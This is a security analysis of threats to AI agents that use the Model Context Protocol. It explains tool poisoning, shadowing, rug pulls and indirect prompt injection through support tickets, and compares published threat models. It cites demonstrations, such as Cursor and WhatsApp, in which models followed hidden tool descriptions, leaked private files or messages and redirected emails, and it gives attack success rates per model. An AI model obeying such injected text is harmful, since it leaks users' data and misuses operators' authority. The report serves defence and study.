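# Threat model for language-model agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol

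## How a tool call travels through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use tools provided by other programs. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs another program to look up an order or send an email. MCP gives the two sides a common way to describe such work, request it and report the outcome, so developers do not have to write a new connector for every pairing of application and service. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version in November 2024. Versions are named by date, and the fifth and current one, 2026-07-28, is the largest revision so far. Developers download the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026)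 reports over 950 servers in Claude's own directory, with millions of daily users.

A threat model describes who could attack a system, how, and for what purpose. MCP needs its own because, unusually, a language model chooses which tool to call and with what arguments, and it chooses partly based on text that the tool servers supply.

### Host, client, server and model

The official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview calls the AI application the user works with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, the host. A server is a program, local or remote, that offers tools and data. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. For example, if Visual Studio Code connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and to a server that gives access to local files, it runs two clients.

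A tool is a function that the server runs on request, for example to query a database, write a file, or call another company's service. The server advertises each tool with a tool definition containing a name, a prose description, a schema of the arguments the tool accepts, and optional annotations about how it behaves. Servers can also offer resources (files or records that the host fetches) and prompts (templates that a user picks from a menu). The difference that matters for security is that the model can start a tool call itself, whereas the host application decides what to do with resources and the user starts a prompt, as the Model Context Protocol guide to server concepts explains.

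MCP governs the messages between client and server, not the model itself. Each host decides how to use the model and how to arrange the text the model reads. Third-party text and the user's request therefore come together inside the host, where the standard can make recommendations but can enforce little.

All messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling a function in another program by sending it structured text. A request has an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the response repeats the identifier so that the sender can match the two. The protocol defines two standard ways to carry these messages. With the *stdio* transport, the client launches a local server as a subprocess, and the two exchange lines of text over standard input and standard output, the channels that command-line programs use to read and print. A local server typically serves one client and, unless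 someone confines it, runs with the rights of the user who started it. With the *Streamable HTTP* transport, the client sends each message to a remote server's web address as a separate HTTP request. A remote server typically serves many clients and needs a way to identify them.

### A shop's assistant

Take an imaginary online shop whose support staff work with an AI assistant. The assistant is the host, and it has clients for three remote servers:

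- The ticket server belongs to the company whose help-desk software the shop rents. It reads support tickets.
- The order server is the shop's own work and stands in front of its order database. It can look up an order and issue a refund.
- The email server belongs to an email provider and sends messages from the shop's address.

An employee asks the assistant to summarise ticket 4127 and refund the customer if the shop's rules allow it. The rules (say, damaged goods only, within thirty days of delivery) are in the instructions the shop gave the assistant during setup.

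### From the tool list to the refund

Before the employee types anything, each of the three clients sends its server a `tools/list` request, and each server returns its tool definitions. The reply also includes a lifetime, five minutes in the documentation's example, during which the client may reuse the list. A server may show callers different tools depending on the permissions in their credentials, so the order server could hide the refund tool from a trainee's assistant.

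The host merges the three lists into one registry and places the definitions in the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. A host with many servers can instead load definitions as needed. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification of tools recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for instance with a prefix for each server. It warns against relying on the name a server gives itself, which may not be unique either. The descriptions reach the model as prose, and a hostile server can write prose that steers the model, an attack called tool poisoning.

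With the tool definitions and the employee's request in its context, the model generates a proposed call, which consists of a tool name and a set of arguments. This proposal is only text and has not yet affected anything in the outside world. The host then determines which server owns the tool and either proceeds with the call or stops.

At this point the host may ask the user to approve the call. MCP's maintainers recommend that a human should always be able to deny a tool call and that applications should show confirmation prompts. In standards language, "should" marks a recommendation that implementers can set aside if they have a reason, while a requirement would use "must". MCP also prescribes no particular form of approval. Some hosts show a dialog for each call, and others let users approve in advance a set of operations they regard as safe. The shop would probably approve ticket reading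 in advance and ask for confirmation only for refunds, since an employee who had to click through a dialog for every ticket would soon stop reading the dialogs.

If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request. For the ticket, leaving out the HTTP headers, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_ticket",
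    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4127" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Order 88310. The kettle came with a cracked lid. Could I have my money back?"
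      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool's name and the ticket number. The client added the rest, including the declaration under `_meta` that it supports "elicitation", meaning it can put a server's questions to the user. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but a remote server may require an OAuth access token, which the client then sends with every request. Local servers take their credentials from the environment of the machine they run on.

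The server's developers decide what it does between request and reply. If the request itself is invalid, for example because it names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool fails while running, for example because a date is in the wrong format or a connection to another service fails, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in words. Clients should pass that explanation to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again, which means that the model also reads and acts on the text of error messages.

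A server may also need input from the user before it can finish a call. Suppose the order server requires explicit confirmation before it issues a refund. It answers the refund call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains its question. The client asks the employee the question, then sends the original call again with a new identifier and the answer. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows the server to include an opaque string, `requestState`, that the client must send back unchanged, so that the server can resume without having stored anything. Because the string passes through the client, the server must assume that an attacker may have altered it.

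When the ticket's text comes back, the host adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model now reads everything it read before, plus the complaint about the kettle, and proposes to look up order 88310. When the delivery date comes back, the model compares it with the shop's rules and proposes a refund, then perhaps an email to tell the customer. On another run, it might skip the email or send it first. With the email, one sentence from the employee has led to four tool calls on three servers, and the model chose the last three calls based on text that the customer partly wrote.

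### What the version of July 2026 changed

In version 2025-11-25 and earlier, the same exchange began with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` request, and the two sides agreed on a protocol version and on the features each supported. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to everything it sent afterwards. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this identifier tied the client to the copy of the server that issued it. A company running many copies of a server therefore needed equipment to route each client to the right copy, and a session store that all copies could reach.

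Version 2026-07-28 removes the handshake and the session. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, as in the exchange above, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn in advance what a server supports. Every server must be able to answer this request, but clients do not have to send it. Over HTTP, the client also repeats the method and the tool's name in the headers, so a gateway between client and server can route or refuse a call without opening the message body. A server that processes the body must reject any request whose headers and body do not match.

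The lifetime on tool lists is also new, as is a recommendation that servers return their tools in the same order each time. Both save the client repeated work. Clients can subscribe to notices that a list has changed, but delivery is best-effort, and the maintainers advise clients to keep polling too. A client may keep showing the model an outdated definition for a while.

Servers can also no longer send the client requests of their own over an open connection. They can only reply `input_required` to a request that the client has already made. The maintainers' reasoning is that every prompt shown to a user should trace back to something that the user or the agent started. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists one of these server requests, sampling, as deprecated, along with two lesser features. In sampling, the server asks the host's model to write some text for it. All three features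 will keep working for at least twelve months.

The loss of sessions also changes how servers keep track of state between calls, and this may be the most interesting of the changes for security. A server that must remember something, such as a half-filled shopping basket, now returns a state handle, an identifier that the model copies into the arguments of later calls. The maintainers consider this an improvement on hidden session state because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. However, bookkeeping that ordinary software used to do now depends on a language model copying a string correctly. The specification advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat a handle only as a name, and to check on every call whether the caller may use it.

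Old and new versions of the protocol will run side by side for some time. The Model Context Protocol page on versioning labels versions up to 2025-11-25 "legacy", those from 2026-07-28 onward "modern", and software that supports both "dual-era". Whether a finding from an attack study of a legacy version applies to modern ones depends on where the weakness lay. A weakness in the session machinery may be gone, but the July 2026 changes do very little about weaknesses in what the model reads.

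### Instructions and data in one stream

JSON-RPC keeps the tool's name, the arguments and the result in separate fields. The host loses that separation when it calls the model, because it combines the shop's rules, the tool definitions, the employee's request and the customer's ticket into one sequence of text. Hosts generally mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. This makes models tend to treat the parts differently but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary*, a post by Wallarm, which sells API security, contrasts this with SQL databases. There a programmer can send the command separately from the values it applies to, so that nothing a customer types into a form can run as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so any sentence in the context can, in principle, affect what the model does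 next.

This is often what the user wants. The official guide to server concepts gives an example with three servers, one for travel bookings, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. A template from the travel server leads the model to call a tool on the weather server, and the guide presents this as the main benefit of connecting several servers. Likewise, in the shop, the model looks up order 88310 only because a customer's ticket mentions it.

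Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives inside data that someone asked the model to read. For example, a customer might address part of a ticket to the assistant instead of the staff, hoping for a refund that the rules forbid. The customer would need no access to the shop's systems beyond the form for opening a ticket. Such text is hard to filter out because honest customers also ask for refunds. The difference is whether the model issues the refund because the rules allow it or because it follows the ticket's text as an instruction, which can't be determined from the ticket's wording alone.

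Computer security has an older term for this situation, the "confused deputy", which means a program that is misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Here, the assistant is allowed to issue refunds, but the customer isn't. If the ticket's text leads the assistant to issue a refund against the rules, the order server receives a well-formed request with a valid token from the proper client, and nothing in the request shows that the customer prompted it.

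MCP's security guidance for version 2025-11-25 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack on proxy servers that connect clients to a third party's service. The attacker exploits consent that the user gave earlier, and that is still stored in a browser cookie, to obtain access tokens without the user's approval. This attack doesn't involve a language model, so a deputy can be confused without prompt injection. A prompt injection that only corrupts the summary of a ticket is not a confused deputy attack in this sense, because it doesn't use anyone's authority.

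Both ideas depend on trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. The shop has one wherever text or a request from the customer, the help-desk company or the email provider enters the assistant, and another where the order server accepts a call that a model composed. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, a server should also not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this. The connections are separate, but *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a malicious server needs no channel to other servers because it can use the model as a relay. For example, the help-desk company's server has no connection to the shop's order database, but it passes whatever a customer writes in a ticket to a model that can ask for refunds.

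## What is at stake, who can attack, and how published threat models sort the risks

A threat model for the shop's assistant must name the assets worth protecting, the possible attackers, the trust boundaries those attackers would have to cross, and the assumptions about how each component behaves. Authors often leave the assumptions unstated. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* is an exception. Vault stores passwords and keys, and the document lists tool poisoning among the threats to Vault's MCP server but explicitly excludes concerns about the underlying AI model. This exclusion is reasonable because HashiCorp doesn't choose which model its customers use. But if a shop collected such a document from each of its server vendors, none would cover the model, which decides which tools to call.

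### What the shop can lose

A survey of attacks on AI agents (Dehghantanha, 2026, in *SoK*) lists four kinds of asset: sensitive data, credentials, the machines and cloud resources the agent uses, and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. In the shop, the sensitive data are customers' names, addresses, orders and complaints. The credentials are the access tokens that the three clients present and the database password, which only the order server holds.

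Integrity of behaviour here concerns the assistant's power to issue refunds and send email from an address that customers trust. Someone who steers the assistant can use that power without seeing a token. Storing tokens carefully therefore protects against theft but does little to prevent this misuse.

The shop can lose money even if no refund goes out, because it pays for the text its model reads and writes, and often for the services behind the tools. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic, uses the term "denial of wallet" in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) for attacks that run up this bill with excessive calls. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) adds another asset, the server's position on the network. A server that fetches web addresses on request may be able to reach internal machines that an outsider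 can't.

### Attackers, sorted by what they control

Dehghantanha distinguishes unprivileged outsiders, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised services. For MCP, it is more useful to classify attackers by which part of the exchange they control. A criminal who slips bad code into a server's software package and one who breaks into the help-desk company both gain control of a server, and can then do much the same things.

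A malicious server can put text in front of the model through its tool definitions and its results, and it receives whatever arguments the model sends it. Its other capabilities depend on where it runs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the official software development kits do not defend the client against a malicious local server that uses the stdio transport, because anyone who runs such a server has already let it execute code. A remote server does not run code on the client's machine, so it has to work through the model or find a bug in the client.

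A server can also become harmful after the shop has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that traces rug pulls to four conditions: the operator can change the server's logic at any time, nobody checks it continuously, a change does not trigger a new approval, and users already trust the server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that also used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, and the assistant then exposed WhatsApp messages. This could happen to the shop even if the operator is honest, because an intruder at the help-desk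 company would inherit the trust that the shop placed in that company months earlier.

The customer with a ticket form has much less control and can only write text that the agent will read. Dehghantanha points out that such an attacker doesn't have to be a user of the agent. The coalition's paper cites a case very similar to the shop's, in which researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to expose private tables in a database it reached through MCP. The customer usually gets no direct reply from the model, so they gain from the attack only if the assistant has a tool that sends, publishes or pays, and the shop's assistant has two such tools.

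Other tenants are a danger when several organisations share one server, as the help-desk company's customers do. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that in May 2025 a flaw in the MCP server run by Asana, a project-management company, mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. Such a flaw can expose one customer's data to another even when nobody is trying to steal it.

A malicious client skips the model and sends requests straight to a server. Padilla looked for servers that would accept such requests. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% had no OAuth authentication. Across the confirmed servers he counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access control, and the tests found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the developers. A server that offers only public data may not need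 authentication, but it is harder to justify leaving shell tools open. A scanner can probably test open servers more easily than closed ones, so the share without OAuth among all servers may be lower than 91.8%.

### Harm without an attacker

The model might also refund order 88301 when the ticket lists 88310. Gaire and colleagues list such accidents alongside attacks, under the three usual headings of computer security. Integrity can suffer because someone tampers with a tool or because the model calls a legitimate tool with the wrong parameters. Confidentiality can suffer through theft or because a tool with overly broad access brings private data into the context or the logs. Availability can suffer because an attacker sends a flood of requests or because an agent gets stuck in a loop.

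Some accidents can happen even when the model makes no mistake. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating a call has no further effect. If the connection drops after the order server has paid a refund and the client sends the request again, the customer may receive the money twice unless the server's developers have planned for repeated requests.

With MCP, accidental errors are hard to separate from attacks, because a mistaken refund request and one induced by an attacker can look identical at the order server. Many threat models still leave accidental errors out and treat them as a quality problem. The same difficulty shows in the scheme by Gaire and colleagues, which has eight categories of security problem and four of safety problem, with prompt injection in both lists.

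### How deployment changes the picture

The coalition's paper compares three arrangements. In the all-local pattern, host and server run on the same machine. No other tenant shares the server, and over stdio nobody on the network can reach it. But the server typically runs with the user's own rights and is only as secure as the laptop. The coalition therefore recommends running local servers in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access. It also recommends stdio rather than HTTP for them, because a local server that listens over HTTP may be open to DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a web page act as a malicious client by sending the server messages through the user's browser.

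The shop's order server fits the single-tenant remote pattern, in which one organisation has a hosted server to itself. Someone who compromises that server does not automatically gain access to the employee's laptop. But the server is reachable over a network, so it must authenticate its clients, and the clients must store their tokens safely.

The ticket and email servers follow the multi-tenant pattern, in which a provider runs one server for many customers. Security depends heavily on the isolation between customers, which the shop cannot inspect. The coalition advises choosing a server hosted by the service's own provider over one from a third party, which at least avoids adding another company to trust.

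Moving a server changes who can reach it and how much damage it could do if it became malicious. It makes little difference to a customer who writes a hostile ticket, because the ticket's text enters the model's context in all three patterns.

### What the published models count

Besides the coalition's paper, the survey by Gaire and colleagues and the NSA's sheet, two academic-style analyses from March 2026 try to list the threats to MCP systematically. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, apply two older methods from Microsoft. STRIDE sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. DREAD rates each threat from 0 to 10 on each of damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability,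 for a total of up to 50. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, instead examine each element of the specification for what an attacker could control there.

| Threat model | What it counts | How it sorts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | 34 threats in 12 categories | By how specific each threat is to MCP | No severity scores |
| Huang and colleagues | 57 threats in five components | By STRIDE type and DREAD score | Only one repudiation threat |
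| Shen and colleagues | 38 threats in five groups | By the kind of remedy | Threats that nobody has yet demonstrated |
| Gaire and colleagues | Eight security and four safety categories | By attack or unintended harm | No severity scores |
| NSA | Eight areas of concern, with real cases | By weak point in design or practice | No sorting by attacker, no scores |

The totals are a poor guide to which model is more complete, because the models count threats differently. The coalition refers to "nearly forty" threats, but its numbered list has 34. Huang and colleagues count ordinary tool poisoning, an "advanced" form of it, and the poisoning of whole tool schemas as three threats, each in a different component, so their total is larger partly because they divide threats more finely.

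The DREAD scores look more exact than they are, because they rest on Huang and colleagues' own judgement and on an industry list of the top 25 MCP vulnerabilities. Tool poisoning gets 46.5 out of 50, which is partly why they chose it for their experiments. The score for exposing configuration files that contain API keys and authentication tokens, for instance in a public code repository, is hard to defend. This risk gets zero for damage, zero for affected users and a total of 10, which counts as low, but such a leak could give a stranger a working token for the shop's refund tool.

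They also list only one repudiation threat, missing audit logs, which seems too few. When a refund goes wrong, the cause could be the employee, the customer's ticket or an error by the model, and the shop will want to know which.

Shen and colleagues apply the strictest rule for inclusion, listing a threat only if someone had documented it in a laboratory or in real use. This keeps out speculation but also misses new attacks. They group threats by the engineering work needed to address them, which is probably the most practical of the five groupings. They also checked five MCP security tools against the list and report that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their tool-by-tool breakdown lists only ten distinct threats. None of the tools covers indirect prompt injection, the attack that the shop's customers could carry out.

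All five models predate the July 2026 specification, which removed sessions and unsolicited server requests, so some of their entries are obsolete for modern versions. Shortly before the specification's release, the security company Akamai said it expected attackers to find new openings in state that applications manage themselves, interactive interfaces that servers can show to users, and long-running background tasks. The Model Context Protocol project has since listed a shared, layered view of MCP's attack surfaces among its Security Interest Group's tasks.

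### How new is the risk?

The Coalition for Secure AI argues that MCP needs "a fundamentally different threat model". Its main reason is that existing frameworks "assume components behave predictably according to predefined logic", but MCP puts a language model at the centre of security decisions, and the model's behaviour depends on natural-language input.

This claim is partly wrong about the frameworks it names. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) presents one of them, MAESTRO, as designed specifically for AI agents. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* reports that the gaps MAESTRO was meant to fill included the unpredictability of non-deterministic models. So at least one existing framework makes the opposite assumption.

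The charge fits STRIDE better. Analysts who use STRIDE first draw a system as processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then ask what could go wrong with each. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* argues that this method breaks down for an AI agent because the agent can be all four at once, and because one process may trust it while another should treat it as hostile. One threat in the analysis by Huang and colleagues fits STRIDE poorly. They file "unpredictable behavior" from model instability under denial of service because STRIDE has no type for it, but a model that unpredictably refunds the wrong customer has not denied service to anyone. STRIDE accommodated their other 56 threats without much trouble.

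Classical security also deals with unpredictable components by not relying on them. Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything runs. The model then hardly needs to be predictable, just as a bank's website does not need to predict what visitors will type. Validation works well against a call that breaks a rule the software can check, such as a refund larger than the order, but less well when the call looks permissible and only the reason for it is wrong. The shop wants the assistant to use judgement about damaged kettles, so it has to leave the model some choice, and a hostile ticket can influence that choice.

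The coalition's own list gives further grounds for doubt. Of its 34 threats, it classes 19 as conventional, such as stolen tokens and missing logs. Eight more are known threats that take a different form or grow worse with MCP, and only seven are specific to MCP. Three of those seven are also familiar. Identity spoofing through weak authentication is old, lookalike names troubled software registries long before MCP, and unauthorised "shadow" servers resemble the unapproved software that IT departments already deal with. The other four are tool poisoning, the poisoning of whole schemas, the poisoning of content that tools retrieve, and overreliance on the model's judgement. All four exist because a model reads text and then acts on it. The coalition places prompt injection, the general form of the first three, among the known threats.

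Evidence from real software is a better guide to how much each threat matters than a count of threats. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) went through the CVE database, the public catalogue of software flaws, and confirmed 24 entries about MCP up to February 2026. Sixteen were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, which are long-familiar ways to make a program run commands or open files it shouldn't. Poor input checking caused 18 of the 24. He, Patel and Wang note that attackers can exploit the server-side flaws directly, without involving a language model. Padilla describes MCP's vulnerabilities as native to its design, yet his confirmed findings include SQL injection, which is decades older than MCP, and path traversal, another old flaw, through the markers that MCP uses to page through long lists.

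These findings are weaker evidence against the coalition than they seem. The CVE database records flaws in particular products that a developer can fix, and a model's general tendency to follow instructions in data is not that kind of flaw. He and colleagues deliberately studied software flaws and excluded prompt injection. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) has a similar limit. It sorts 51 standard types of software weakness under MCP's tools, resources, prompts and protocol, which shows that the existing categories apply widely to MCP servers. Because it started from a catalogue of known weaknesses, it could not have revealed one that the catalogue lacks.

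The old and new problems also combine. Before a fix in December 2025, Anthropic's own MCP server for the version-control program Git passed arguments to Git's command line without proper checks. He and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this ordinary command injection flaw either by controlling a client or by influencing the tool's arguments through prompt injection. The second route lets people who can't connect to the server exploit the flaw. The coalition's paper describes a habit that makes this worse, in which developers assume that input is safe once a language model has processed it, although the model may rephrase a malicious value without making it harmless.

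The coalition's case therefore holds, but more narrowly than the coalition claims. Existing methods cover most of what can go wrong with an MCP deployment, and an organisation that ignored them to focus on AI-specific threats would leave its servers open to ordinary attacks. But these methods deal poorly with a component that has real authority and takes instructions from anyone whose text reaches it.

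## Tool advertisement: text from the server that steers the model

The help-desk company and the email provider write part of what the model will read in their replies to `tools/list`. The host usually includes this text in every call to the model, even if the model never uses the tools described. A host that loads definitions only as needed exposes the model to less of this text, but must still load a tool's definition before the model can use it.

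### What the model reads and what the user sees

A tool definition in version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may have a title, icons and a schema for the results, in addition to the name, description, argument schema and annotations. The title and icons are for display, according to the specification's *Tools* page. The model works mainly from the name, the description and the argument schema, which can include a description of each argument. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP doesn't limit the length or content of a tool's description. A server could therefore show the employee the title "Ticket reader" and give the model three pages of text.

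Legitimate tool descriptions also steer the model. The specification advises a server that hands out shopping baskets to state in the tool description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can account for it. The description of the shop's refund tool might reasonably include an instruction to look up the order first. A host that removed every instruction from descriptions would make the tools work worse.

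Users generally see much less than the model does. For its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the security firm Invariant Labs tested the AI code editor Cursor and found that the confirmation dialog showed a simplified tool name, and that even the extended view left out part of what the model was about to send. Huang and colleagues found that some hosts display tool descriptions on a settings page during setup but make the important details hard to see once the tools are in use.

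The model reads the tool definitions from all servers together, so a description from one server can affect calls to another server's tools. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false information about how to address emails. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the visible log showed the change only in the arguments of the call. This attack, which researchers call "shadowing", works even if the model never calls the malicious tool, because the model only has to read the tool's description.

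### Poisoned descriptions, schemas and names

Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. In its basic experiment, the description of a tool for adding numbers contained instructions for the model to read private files first and pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor's agent followed the instructions and sent the attacker's server a private key and a configuration file of a kind that often holds credentials for other servers.

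Other parts of a tool definition can also steer the model. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) tested four such parts of the argument schema in Cursor. When instructions were in the field that gives an argument's type, Cursor rejected the definition as invalid. When they were in the list of required arguments, the model tried to follow them, but Cursor refused the resulting call because it contained an unknown argument. The model also followed instructions in a made-up extra field, and that call went through. The last test used no instructions, only an argument whose name suggested which private content belonged in it, and the model supplied that content.

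Kosman tested one host and reports one outcome for each variant, so the results show that schema poisoning is possible but not how often it works. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest, based on tests in July 2026, that current models rarely act on text that appears only in a schema. But their breakdown by type of attack has no separate figure for schemas, so this question seems open.

Tool names cause a different problem, because the host uses them to decide which server receives a call. If the email provider's server began to offer a tool called `get_order`, a host that merged the servers' tool lists carelessly could send customers' order numbers to the email provider. The shared name could be an accident or a deliberate imitation. The NSA warns that clients often have no way to specify a unique tool, so an outside server's response can replace the legitimate one.

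A rug pull can be just a change to a tool's definition. Microsoft (2026) gives an example in which a finance team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. A developer later adds hidden instructions to the tool's description without changing its name or visible summary. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them along with the bank-details check. Each step looks normal because the analyst has permission to read the invoices and the company has approved the server. Microsoft presents this as a typical pattern rather than a case at a named company. The attack works only where a changed description does not trigger a new approval.

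### The WhatsApp demonstration

The WhatsApp case that the NSA describes comes from Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) and combines several of these problems. The malicious server was connected alongside the trusted WhatsApp server and had a single tool, which offered a fact of the day.

When the malicious server started a second time, it returned a different description, and the host did not notify the user of the change. The new description gave the model false instructions for sending WhatsApp messages. The next time the user sent one, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and attached the chat history from its context. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the chat history because the user's own account sent the message.

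Cursor asked the user to confirm, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would check. The message looked like a short greeting because the rest of it was past the right edge of the visible field. The model never called the malicious server's tool. Running that server in a sandbox would not have helped either, because it only returned text.

Invariant Labs showed that the attack worked in Cursor but gave no success rate, and the model could leak only chats it had already loaded. Still, the demonstration shows that the attacker needed to control little. A host that compared the new description with the approved one would have caught the switch, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

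### How often models follow poisoned definitions

Huang and colleagues tested seven applications in November 2025. The paper calls these applications clients, though each is a host that contains clients. Each host connected to a malicious server with four poisoned tools. The tools were designed to obtain private files, log the user's actions, display a link with a hidden destination, and get the host to download and run a script.

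| Host | Model | Private files | Logging | Hidden link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
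| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Default selection | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The attack succeeded fully in five of the 28 combinations and partly in seven. Cline ran the remote script, according to Huang and colleagues' table, although they praise its consistent security posture. Cline and Cursor both ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so this test is a weak measure of poisoning. Some of the safe verdicts were also unrelated to security. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the tool could not produce a clickable link.

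They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different clients. The table shows this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Cursor, which accounts for most of the failures, ran with its default selection of models, so the comparison can't separate Cursor's effect from that of its models. And where Claude Desktop resisted, they mostly credit the model's refusals.

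A much larger test suggests the opposite. Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace ran it on 22–24 July 2026 with 18 models and 11 agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build hosts. As a baseline, they also ran the models through OpenAI's plain programming interface. Each model got a harmless task and had access to one legitimate and one malicious server. In 45 scenarios, most with poisoned descriptions, the malicious server supplied text designed to make the model do something the user hadn't asked for, usually leak a planted secret.

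The attack success rate, here the share of scored attempts, was 22.9% overall (2,113 of 9,215). To count as a success, a harmful call had to leave the framework or a request had to reach the attacker's test machine. The rates by model were:

| Model (July 2026) | Successful attacks / scored attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
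| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 / 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 / 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
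| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 / 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

The planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's machine in only 255 cases, or 2.8% of scored attempts. This probably understates the harm, because about half of the successes were calls to a tool on the malicious server itself, which in the experiment only recorded the call. In a real attack, the attacker would already have whatever the model put in the arguments of such a call.

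Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the twelve deliberately checks descriptions. The other three differ for mechanical reasons. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completes the outgoing call specified in a poisoned description. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each framework does its normal work, and they warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, doesn't allow two tools with the same name, which blocked 250 attempts before any model read the text. Without those attempts, its rate would have been 25%, similar to the others. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, probably because it presents tools to the model as program code.

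However, the host has some influence that the averages don't show. The success rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups, and the median variation per model was 10.2 points. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choosing a resistant model helps most, but the host can make a substantial difference for a less resistant one.

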